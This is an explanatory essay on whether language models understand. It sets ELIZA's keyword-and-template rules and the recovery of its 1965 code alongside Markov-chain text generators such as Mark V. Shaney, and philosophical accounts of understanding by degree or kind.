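# Whether Language Models Understand by Degrees, and the Programs since ELIZA That Wrote Convincing Text without Understanding

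## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model understands?

Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use them to answer questions, write software and converse on almost any subject. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether these programs understand any of what they write. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, begins with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. By the 1960s, people were typing sentences to ELIZA, a program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) that replied mostly by rearranging what they had typed.

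It is useful to compare how an old program and a new one respond to the same sentence. In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new model. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), includes the model's full reply to a user who typed "why can't i find love in san francisco". The reply opens with the reassurance that many people struggle with dating there and that the cause is not usually something wrong with them. Nine numbered points follow, including that ambitious people treat dating as a search problem and that many residents expect to leave within a few years. The reply ends by asking whether the user has trouble meeting people, or whether things start and then fail to deepen.

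ELIZA's reply for this comparison has to be worked out by hand. Hay (2024), who compared three surviving versions of the program's script, reprints a rule for sentences that contain "why can't you". ELIZA changes "I" to "you" before it looks for a match, so the rule applies to "Why can't I find love in San Francisco?" It copies whatever follows "why can't you" into a ready-made sentence. Unless another rule takes precedence, the result is DO YOU THINK YOU SHOULD BE ABLE TO FIND LOVE IN SAN FRANCISCO.

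That is a reasonable reply, and a therapist might give it. But the same rule would turn "why can't i blarg" into a question about whether the user should be able to blarg. The newer reply is longer and far more informative, but that does not settle what it would take for either program to have understood the sentence. The answer depends on what kind of program a language model is, what exactly the program is supposed to have understood, and what understanding is.

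### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the answer to the next layer. The network's output for a given input depends on how the layers connect, which programmers choose, and on the weights, which a training procedure sets.

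The pieces of text are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the tokens so far, the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that a particular token comes next, for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", Millière and Buckner suggest, a model might give the highest probability to "be". To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the lengthened text. The nine points about San Francisco came out in this way, token by token.

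Good predictions depend on how the words in a text relate to one another. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", "it" refers to the class, not the student. Most language models handle such connections with a design called the transformer. Each token enters the network as a generic list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts that list by mixing in information from other tokens, giving the most weight to the most relevant ones. By the last layers, the numbers for "it" can reflect the sentence containing the word.

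Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a collection of websites, books, articles and computer code that often contains trillions of words. Whenever it gives the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given the sentence about San Francisco, it might well continue in the voice of the person complaining.

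Later training, also called posttraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on selected examples of requests and good responses. They then have people rank responses and adjust the model towards the kind ranked highly, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The reassuring opening and the questions at the end of the San Francisco reply probably come largely from this stage.

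### Which system, and what is it supposed to understand?

The question "Does it understand?" doesn't specify the system or what is to be understood. In their 2026 review, *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose always asking "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target of understanding.

The question of whether a language model understands can refer to different kinds of system. Someone who asks whether language models understand English may mean a whole class of programs, before anyone has trained a particular one. Chen and colleagues call this a base system, which is different from a "base model". A trained system is one particular model with its weights fixed, such as GPT‑5.3 Instant. An embedded system is a trained model with access to something else while it runs, such as the internet or a person who supplies step-by-step hints. A distributed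 system is the whole ensemble, such as the model together with the person giving the hints. Claims about human understanding vary in the same way. A graduate may be able to follow a proof in logic only with pencil and paper, and one can ask whether the scientific community understands something that no single member of it does.

The San Francisco reply is a good reason to be careful here, because near the end it includes a claim that the user is moving to New York soon. The user's sentence doesn't mention a move, and OpenAI doesn't explain the claim in its comment on the exchange. The program may have had access to notes on the user from earlier conversations, in which case the system to assess is the model together with those notes. If the detail was instead fabricated, the most personal sentence in the reply has no connection with the user.

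We need to be just as careful in specifying what the program is supposed to understand. For a single sentence, that could be the English words, the dating habits of a city, or the person who typed the sentence. A program might do well on the first two and have no grasp of the third.

Someone who understands a chess opening can explain what each move is for and what would go wrong if the moves came in a different order. Chen and colleagues connect this sort of ability with the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that grasping how something works comes down to being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding a grieving person may require something else. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that one has to put oneself in the other person's shoes, and that doing so requires an experience of what grief is like. If they are right, a language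 model could understand the opening but not the grief, and the question "Does it understand?" would have no sensible yes-or-no answer. The example also suggests that "understand" may not mean quite the same thing in every case.

### Three views of what kind of answer to expect

Two people can agree on the system and the target and still expect different kinds of answer.

On the binary view, a system either understands something or does not. Getting a pun is like this for most listeners, who either notice the word's second meaning or miss it.

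On the degree view, a system can understand something more or less well. An apprentice with a year in a garage understands car engines better than most drivers but less well than the mechanic in charge. Chen and colleagues treat it as part of the commonsense starting point in philosophy that the better someone understands a thing, the better they appreciate how its parts connect. Theories differ a good deal on what makes one person's understanding better than another's.

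The different-kind view, which is specifically about language models, holds that they may understand in a different way from people, rather than to a greater or lesser degree. People's understanding can also differ in this way. An obstetrician who has never given birth and a mother with no medical training both understand childbirth. Each could teach the other something about it, and it would be odd to rank their understanding on a single scale.

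None of these views settles whether a particular program understands. A person who holds the binary view can believe that GPT‑5.3 Instant understands English, and one who holds the degree view can believe that ELIZA understands nothing. Someone might also think that understanding a pun is all-or-nothing but that understanding an engine is a matter of degree. The different-kind view also allows for degrees within a kind, since some obstetricians understand childbirth better than others.

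The degree view is compatible with yes-or-no statements about understanding. A driving examiner passes or fails each candidate, although driving skill varies continuously and the pass mark could have been slightly higher. Similarly, a person who says that a model "understands French" may mean that its degree of understanding is above some threshold. The binary view is the stronger claim that understanding itself does not come in degrees.

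In practice it can be hard to tell a difference of degree from a difference of kind. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and who then sees the two to scale as a bowling ball and a peppercorn. One could describe the resulting improvement as a deeper understanding of the same fact, or as a new kind of understanding that requires conscious imagination. Chen and colleagues do not rule out either description.

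### What understanding consists in, and what is evidence of it

Arguments about machine understanding often confuse evidence of understanding with understanding itself. When a model scores well on a test, people may take the score as evidence that the model understands, or they may take performing well to be what understanding is. Measles illustrates the difference. A rash is evidence of measles, but the disease is an infection with a particular virus, and a person can have the rash without the virus or, for some days, the virus without the rash.

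Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, calculates nothing and retrieves its answers from a look-up table, which lists the distances observed for particular times. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. For two seconds it gives about 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air friction, which affects the observed distances, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

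Two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, and considers performance on the test to be at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION understands them more deeply, because it contains the relationship between time and distance, while LOOK-UP's table only lists some consequences of that relationship. Dr Decode treats the scores only as indirect evidence. The two agree about every number and about how both programs work. Another test may not settle the matter, because they disagree about what a test result means.

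EQUATION stands for model-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the target. LOOK-UP stands for ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what the system can do. But someone who holds an ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION if they count performance on new cases as part of the ability, because EQUATION can answer questions about times missing from the table and LOOK-UP can't.

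Some philosophers also require that the model or the ability came about through the right sort of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex and would be in exactly the same internal state if it had met a different, very similar Alex instead. One might say that the program understands only the Alex it met. Others also require experience, as in the case of grief. Four scientists who each adopted a different one of these standards could study the same program and disagree about whether it understands anxiety, without any of them having misread the data.

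A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well also tend to have relevant knowledge and be able to handle unfamiliar cases. The same score is good evidence about a language model only if models that score well tend to have these things too. Millière and Buckner make a related point using a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying capacity. A model can succeed because the test questions, or something close to them, were in its training data. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its competence.

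A program's own statements about whether it understands are weak evidence at best. When the technology writer John Gruber (2026) complained about the grammar of a web re-creation of ELIZA, the program printed I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. Gruber typed that he was quite sure it didn't, and it printed a question asking how long he had been quite sure. Weizenbaum built the original to fall back on a "content-free remark" when it found no keyword in the input, and the first reply looks like one.

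To judge whether either program understood the sentence about San Francisco, someone with an ability-based account of understanding will try both on further sentences, including odd ones. Someone with a model-based account will want to know how each program got from the question to its reply. This is easy to find out for ELIZA, because Weizenbaum published the script as an appendix to his paper and anyone can follow a sentence through it by hand. It is harder for GPT‑5.3 Instant, because the corresponding facts lie in the weights that training produced, which people can't read the way they can read a script.

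## How did ELIZA hold a conversation?

ELIZA had a general program that took sentences apart and built new ones from the pieces. A separate script, a file of keywords and rules, determined which words the program looked for and what it printed. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum used a script called DOCTOR, which replies roughly as a psychotherapist would. The reply about finding love in San Francisco comes from this script.

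Weizenbaum explained the principle by describing a foreigner who knows little English but has a good ear. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and wants to seem sympathetic, so he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The trick works for almost any sentence that starts with "I am", because he repeats the rest without needing to know what it means.

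### From keyword to reply

The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer at MIT and pressed return twice. The user had to leave out question marks because the operating system treated a question mark as a command to delete the line.

The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried by then held about fifty, so most words in most sentences were not on it. During the same pass, the program swapped pronouns, turning "I" into "you", "my" into "your" and "you" into "I". When it reached a comma or full stop, it threw away everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it had not. It therefore replied to only a single phrase or sentence.

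A sentence may contain several keywords, so the script gives some of them a rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A program that used the first one it found might print YOU SAY YOU KNOW EVERYBODY LAUGHED AT YOU. Because "everybody" has the higher rank, ELIZA instead prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about everybody or nobody usually have a specific person or event in mind. He pointed to rules like this one when he wrote that the script did contain some information about the real world. But the insight into how people talk was his, and for this rule the script contains only a number 2 beside the word "everybody" and a list of replies.

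Each keyword has one or more templates, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules. For the sentence "It seems that you hate me", he gave the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which a zero stands for any number of words, including none. The template divides the sentence into four numbered parts.

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |

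A reassembly rule then gives the form of the reply, here (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program replaces the 3 with the third part of the user's sentence, "hate", and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched, because the sentence has no "me", and the program would have tried the keyword's next template. The last template for a keyword usually fits any sentence that contains it.

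Weizenbaum simplified this example for his readers. DOCTOR swaps the pronouns before it tries a template, so the sentence becomes "It seems that I hate you" and matches the template (0 I 0 YOU). This template has seven reassembly rules. The first produces WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU, and the one in Weizenbaum's example is third. The program uses the rules in order and returns to the first only after using them all, so a user who kept typing the same sentence would get seven different replies before the first one repeated.

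The conversation that Weizenbaum published shows the program working down these lists. The user, apparently a young woman, types four sentences in which "my" is the main keyword and a word for a parent comes after it. DOCTOR's script lists four replies for this template, and the program gives them in order, from TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY to WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER. It gave the last reply because that was next on the list, though it sounds like a therapist returning to a theme at the right moment.

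The most sympathetic line in the conversation is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. Its template requires "you are" and, somewhere later in the sentence, "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". "I am not unhappy" also fits, so a user who opened with that sentence would have received the reply I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY.

Some rules consider the surrounding words. The keyword "like" may signal a comparison, as in "You are like my father", or a preference, as in "I like dogs". DOCTOR treats it as a comparison only if "am", "is", "are" or "was" comes earlier in the sentence. Otherwise the program skips "like" and uses another keyword, here "I", to produce YOU SAY YOU LIKE DOGS. This simple test is often right, but it fails on "My father is a man people like", to which the program would reply IN WHAT WAY.

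### Why the boyfriend comes back

For a sentence with no keyword, DOCTOR can print one of four stock remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON, or a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program prints its normal reply and stores a second one for later. It builds the second reply from one of four forms picked at random, such as EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR … and DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR ….

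Early in the published conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". The program discards "Well", prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE and stores a second reply made from the same words. Twelve turns later, after saying that her father is afraid of everybody, she types "Bullies". That is not a keyword, so the program prints its oldest stored reply, which asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come.

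ELIZA printed this last line of the conversation because "Bullies" matched none of its keywords and the oldest remark still stored was the one about the boyfriend. The program had no information about what bullies are. The line seems insightful because a reader can connect the frightened father, the bullies and the boyfriend who makes her do things.

The timing of the reply to "Bullies" was also lucky. Weizenbaum wrote only that a stored reply appears when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. Shrager (2021) gives the details in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, based on the program's code, which he had just found. A counter runs from one to four repeatedly, and the program uses a stored reply only at four. At any other count, the program would have answered "Bullies" with the first of its stock remarks, I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY.

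Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reprinted the conversation and wrote that its continuity was "entirely illusionary", except for the last reply. ELIZA built every other reply from the sentence typed just before it. Only the last reply, which returned to the boyfriend, reused something the user had typed earlier. The program also kept its place in each list from one turn to the next, but this affected only the choice of wording.

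Some scholars have wondered whether the conversation is genuine. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican noticed that the boyfriend reply uses the last of four forms in the published script, although a program working down the list would have started with the first. On ELIZAGEN, a website about the program's history, he took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the conversation more impressive. Anthony Hay answered that, according to the paper, the program chooses among these four forms at random, so it could have picked the last.

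Hay's answer is good, but there are other signs of editing. Marino and Berry (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, report that copies of the conversation in Weizenbaum's papers have handwritten changes. They suspect that Weizenbaum went back and forth between the transcript and the program, adjusting the program to get better dialogue, rather than making the conversation up. The published conversation is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary session went, even if the program could produce every line of it.

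### A role for someone who knows nothing

People in conversation rely on a great deal of shared knowledge. Someone who mentions a boat trip, for example, assumes the listener knows what boats are. Weizenbaum had no practical way to give a program such knowledge, so he looked for a kind of conversation in which one speaker can act as if they know almost nothing.

Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA's conversation on the psychiatric interview, in which a psychiatrist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum made the same point: a patient asked about the fishing fleet in San Francisco does not wonder how such a smart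 man can know nothing about it.

DOCTOR imitates therapists who follow the psychologist Carl Rogers and often repeat a client's statements back in slightly different words. It does this passably by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase, so Weizenbaum did not have to store any facts about boats or fathers. Users had to find a point in the replies themselves. Weizenbaum noted that speakers credit their partners with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" to keep feeling understood.

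The illusion depended on the user's cooperation. Weizenbaum told people to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, and not to step out of that role under any circumstances. When people stepped out of it, he reported in 1967, the replies got worse remarkably quickly. Professionals could be hard to impress even when the program was working well. Shrager reprints a recollection by Jeff Barnett, a programmer who showed a copy of ELIZA to two psychology professors in the 1960s. They laughed and said it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy.

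### When "maybe" means no

Under the published DOCTOR script, the program responds to "maybe" the same way wherever it occurs, by printing YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN or another remark from the same list. A person would interpret the word according to the question it answers. By 1967 Weizenbaum had found a way for a script to do a little of this. A rule could now set up a subcontext, a record of the current topic with extra rules for what the user is likely to type next.

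His example starts with the sentence "Because you are so stubborn". The word "because" triggers the reply IS THAT THE REAL REASON and sets up a subcontext about reasons. The user types "Maybe". In this subcontext "maybe" counts as a no, and the program prints WHAT IS A BETTER REASON THEN. The user then complains of pains in the stomach and head, which sets up a subcontext about pain. The program suggests that the user sees a psychological reason for the headache, and the user again types "Maybe". This time the word counts as a yes, and the program's next reply is based on the assumption that the user hopes to get some relief by coming.

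This is a real advance on the 1966 version, because the same word can now lead to different replies depending on what came before. A rule about the topic determines the reply, whereas the program's earlier return to the subject of the boyfriend depended on a random choice and a counter. But someone still had to foresee each subcontext and write the rules for it. If the script's author had not prepared for a question, the program could not work out how to interpret "maybe" as an answer. Weizenbaum also complained that it could do very little besides generate plausible replies, since it could neither calculate nor reason.

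He therefore wrote a new program, also called ELIZA. It could hold three scripts at once and load more from a disk, so a script for a hospital receptionist could hand the patient over to a script for a specialist. The word "tone" could then mean muscle tone in an internist's script and a sound in an ear specialist's. The program could also do arithmetic and store the results.

In one demonstration, the user types formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, says that a ball has a radius of 10, and asks for the ball's area. The program has no information about what a ball is. It prints that it would be consistent to assume the ball is a circle, and asks whether to go on. When the user types "no", the program proposes a sphere. The user agrees, and the program prints 1256.6359. Later the user says that a globe is a sphere, and the program calculates the globe's area without asking.

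DOCTOR would have responded to the question about the ball's area with WHY DO YOU ASK, which keeps the conversation going and hides that the program can't answer. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum had already written that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. He added that users could correct a program's misunderstandings only if the program revealed them. The new program can draw valid conclusions in a small way, and Weizenbaum was willing to call that understanding because he thought understanding was always relative to a purpose.

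The trade-off was a much narrower range. Only about a dozen keywords led to any rules. Weizenbaum pointed out that "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of them, and that the program could reply only that it did not understand. The program also had little information about the things it measured. It suggested a circle for the ball and later a square for a plate, apparently because the user had mentioned a radius for the ball and a side for the plate.

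### The lost program

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper described the program but did not include its code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a research company near MIT, used that description to write his own version in the programming language Lisp. His version spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a short version by Shrager in BASIC, the language of the first home computers, and hobbyists typed it in and adapted it. Most people who have tried ELIZA have used a descendant of one of these versions. The original, written in an obscure language, MAD-SLIP, for a large IBM machine, was out of public view for half a century.

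In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley went through a box of Weizenbaum's papers over a video call. The first folder they opened contained a printout of the program, 411 lines long, with DOCTOR attached. Hay dates the code to March 1965, about six months before Weizenbaum submitted his paper.

Nobody knew whether this version worked. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting it running on an emulator, a program that imitates the old IBM machine on a modern one. They copied out most of the code by hand because text-recognition software could not handle the printout, and they wrote replacements for several missing functions. On an early attempt, a single missing zero made the program crash as soon as someone typed "Men are all alike", the first line of the published conversation. ELIZA ran on 21 December 2024, for the first time in roughly sixty years.

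The team then gave it the 1966 script and typed in the user's side of the published conversation. The replies matched except in two places, where the script relied on features that the 1965 code lacked. The reply to "Bullies" matched, which makes it unlikely that Weizenbaum had to cheat to get it. The program also has a serious bug. A sentence containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", makes it crash because it treats the number as an address in the computer's memory.

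Weizenbaum's paper mentions only commas and full stops as places where the program cuts a sentence, but the code and the published conversation together show that it also cuts at the word "but". Marino and Berry explain that the conversation would be impossible otherwise. When the user tells the program that it is not very aggressive, "but I think you don't want me to notice that", it replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. Without the cut, it would have added BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT, which would have badly weakened the illusion.

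The printout also contains two earlier drafts of the script. Hay found that between the first and the second, Weizenbaum raised the number of replies for the keyword "what" from three to nine, so that a user who asked a lot of questions would see fewer repetitions. Hay describes the program and its script as gradually getting better at concealing a lack of understanding as they were developed.

Users could also rewrite the script in the middle of a conversation. When a user typed a plus sign, the program displayed PLEASE INSTRUCT ME, and the user could then add rules, replace replies or change a keyword's rank before going back to the conversation. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's play *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a "teacher" could keep improving the program's language.

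This feature only stored rules as the user typed them, so Software Heritage's *ELIZA*, an online exhibit, is generous in comparing it to the way modern language models learn from their interactions with users. In a demonstration by Lane and colleagues, the user adds a rule that responds to "hi" with "hello from" and whatever words came after the "hi". When the user then types "hi there you fun program you", the program prints HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I, because it has no way to judge whether the rule suits the input.

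### Was ELIZA meant to be a chatbot?

DOCTOR was one of several scripts that ran on ELIZA. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of the program between 1965 and 1968, and list scripts for tutoring in mathematics, discussing a poem and parodying Richard Nixon. Another script, by the physicist Edwin Taylor, quizzed students on how to synchronise a clock in San Francisco with one in New York. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later versions, whose code is still missing.

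Shrager goes further and argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret a machine's output, not as a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was a demonstration that became too famous. The title of the 1966 paper supports him, since it describes a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper Weizenbaum also proposes experiments that would make the program's replies systematically worse to find out when people stop believing that a human is typing them. In 2024 researchers found an outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper. It begins with people who think they have been understood when only a fragment of what they said was understood.

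Shrager is probably right about DOCTOR, but the evidence that Weizenbaum did not want to build a conversational program is weaker. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum also looked forward to an improved ELIZA that would learn from many people and become a "useful conversational partner", and the new program of 1967 was a step in that direction. He could have wanted both to study how people talk to machines and to build a machine they could talk to. The publisher's description of *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026), a book Shrager co-wrote, is milder than his paper and calls ELIZA a chatbot inside a "conversational programming environment".

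Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments he had proposed, but a group of psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation, with their own script, YAPYAP. Shrager reports that they valued the program because it kept one side of the conversation stable while they studied the other.

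## How do Markov-chain programs write plausible text, and are language models more of the same?

Weizenbaum wrote every template and stock phrase in ELIZA's script himself, but a Markov-chain program needs no script. It counts which words follow which in an existing text and uses the counts to write more. Language models also learn from existing text and write one small piece at a time, so people sometimes describe them as very large Markov chains. Whether that description is right depends partly on what a program can do with counts alone.

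### Predicting the next word from counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model picks each word on the basis of the n − 1 words before it, which are its context. To estimate how likely a word w is after a context c, the program divides one count from its source text by another:

P(w | c) = (number of times w follows c) / (number of times c occurs).

Suppose the source text is "the cat saw the dog. the dog saw the bird. the bird sang." and the program uses one word of context. The word "the" occurs five times, and "dog" follows it twice, so P(dog | the) = 2/5. If a full stop counts as a word, six rows of the table matter for writing a sentence.

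| Current word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | cat 1/5, dog 2/5, bird 2/5 |
| cat | saw 1 |
| dog | saw 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
| bird | sang 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
| saw | the 1 |
| sang | full stop 1 |

The program starts with "the", picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, and moves to the row for that word. It can write "the cat saw the bird.", a good English sentence that does not occur in the source. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which here is 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.04.

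The program can also write "the cat saw the bird sang.", which is ungrammatical unless the reader supplies a missing "that". Its probability is 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 2/5 × 1/2 × 1, which is also 0.04.

The two sentences are identical up to "bird", where the program uses only the row for "bird". In the source, a full stop follows "bird" once, where the bird is what the dog saw, and "sang" follows it once, where the bird is the singer. The row combines the two cases. The new sentence already has a verb, "saw", which should determine what comes next, but it is two words back and the program no longer uses it.

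Two words of context still allow the bad sentence, because "the bird" also comes once before a full stop and once before "sang". Three words make it impossible, since only a full stop follows "saw the bird". But they make the good sentence impossible too, because only "dog" follows "cat saw the". Every three-word context in this source has exactly one continuation, so the program can only recite the source.

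### Shannon's samples

The method takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 published a study of how vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon (1948) used the method in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to produce imitation English. He printed six samples, each reflecting more of the statistics of English than the one before.

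| What the choice of each letter or word depends on | Start of the sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all letters and the space are equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| The previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
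| The previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon made his samples without a computer. For the third, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He turned to another page, read until he came to the same letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He made the later samples in a similar way, and wrote that going any further would take "enormous" labour.

Shannon also noticed that the samples hold together over about twice the distance the method takes into account. The last sample uses only pairs of words, yet it includes the ten-word run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. He set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending messages, but he concluded that a sufficiently complex random process could represent a source of text satisfactorily. His conclusion leaves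 open what kind of complexity the process needs, and counting longer sequences of words turns out to be a poor way to get it.

### Why longer counts run out

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 10⁴⁷ ten-word strings. Most of those strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any collection of text to contain.

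Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a 334-billion-token collection of web pages, books, code and emails, for strings from documents that people wrote after it was compiled. About 98% of the ten-token strings did not appear in the Pile. An n-gram model that used nine tokens of context and took its counts from the whole Pile would therefore, about 98% of the time, have had a count of zero for the token the person wrote next.

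If the full context does not occur in the source, the program usually backs off, which means it drops the earliest word and tries again. *Infini-gram* (2024) scaled this kind of model up to a trillion tokens, with no fixed limit on context length, and found that combining it with neural language models could improve their predictions. Backing off removes most of the zeros by ignoring the more distant words, whether or not they matter.

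### Mark V. Shaney and its relatives

A program that uses only a short context can still write entertaining text. In the 1980s, one such program began posting as Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain", to net.singles, a dating and relationships group on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. According to Dewdney's 1989 *Scientific American* column, *A Potpourri of Programmed Prose and Prosody*, Bruce Ellis wrote the program from an idea by Don P. Mitchell of Bell Laboratories.

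The program used two words of context. For every pair of words in its source, it stored the words that came next and how often each one followed. It treated punctuation as part of the word it was attached to, so "liquid" and "liquid." were different words, and this gave its sentences beginnings and ends. Dewdney estimated that about half of the sentences were grammatical. From a chemistry textbook, the program produced the instruction "Tie a damp cloth to one end of a solid or liquid."

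For net.singles, Ellis had the program process the group's posts and reply. In one reply, it wrote that it had "spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". Presumably one person had written about an evening with somebody, and another had advised taking something with a grain of salt. Both phrases contain "with a", and the program chose each word based only on the previous two, so after "with a" it could continue with either phrase.

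Some readers suspected satire and demanded that someone pull the plug. Others asked whether Mark was a secret artificial intelligence project. Dewdney says only that a few "may even have thought" Mark was a real person, and he thought the program probably didn't pass for a sane one. In one story, an angry reader drove from the Midwest to Bell Laboratories to confront Mark. In *Mark V Shaney*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Rob Pike (2025) says he thinks this is a garbled version of a dinner invitation. Some net.singles readers were planning a dinner at a conference, and one asked Pike and a colleague whether Mark would like to come.

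How convincing the output is depends heavily on the source text. A University of Washington course slide shows text generated by a chain with two words of context, trained on a 90,000-word philosophical essay. The generated text includes the sentence "We are witnessing the end of the negative form." A reader who finds the essay hard to follow will have trouble telling whether that sentence was copied from it or spliced together from parts of it.

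Several other programs work on the same principle. Dissociated Press, which comes with the text editor Emacs, does roughly what Shannon did with his books. It prints a few words of a text, searches for another place where the last of those words appear, and continues from there. MegaHAL, a chatbot that Jason Hutchens wrote in the 1990s, took a keyword from the user's sentence, built replies from it in both directions, and chose the reply that was most surprising according to its own statistics. On Subreddit Simulator, which opened in 2015, only bots could post, and each bot imitated the comments of one Reddit community. In 2019 another Reddit user opened a version in which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the posts.

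SCIgen, a program by MIT students, writes fake computer science papers using a hand-written grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of parts, with lists of jargon to fill the slots. It is not a Markov chain, although it is often mentioned alongside them. The newsletter Tedium (2019) includes it in a timeline of text generators under 2005, the year a conference accepted one of its papers.

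Dewdney describes a poetry program by Rosemary West that uses the same approach. West divided lines of verse into parts and supplied between 100 and 400 substitutes for each, so that a line about a tree dipping its bare fingers could become "A woman hides five gray kittens". Such a program writes grammatical sentences because a person supplied the grammar, as Weizenbaum did with ELIZA's templates. Any grammar in Mark V. Shaney's output came from the posts it copied, and held for about three words at a time.

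### Is a language model a Markov chain?

A Markov chain is a process that moves randomly from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. For the bird-and-cat program the state is the last word, and for Mark V. Shaney it is the last two. A language model computes its probabilities from all the text in its context window, which has a maximum length, so one can treat the window's contents as a single state. Each added token creates a new state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

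*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that every language model with a fixed vocabulary and context window is equivalent to a Markov chain in this sense. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose only tokens are 0 and 1 and whose context window holds three tokens. The network has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, so a 14-by-14 table describes its behaviour completely. The corresponding table for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries.

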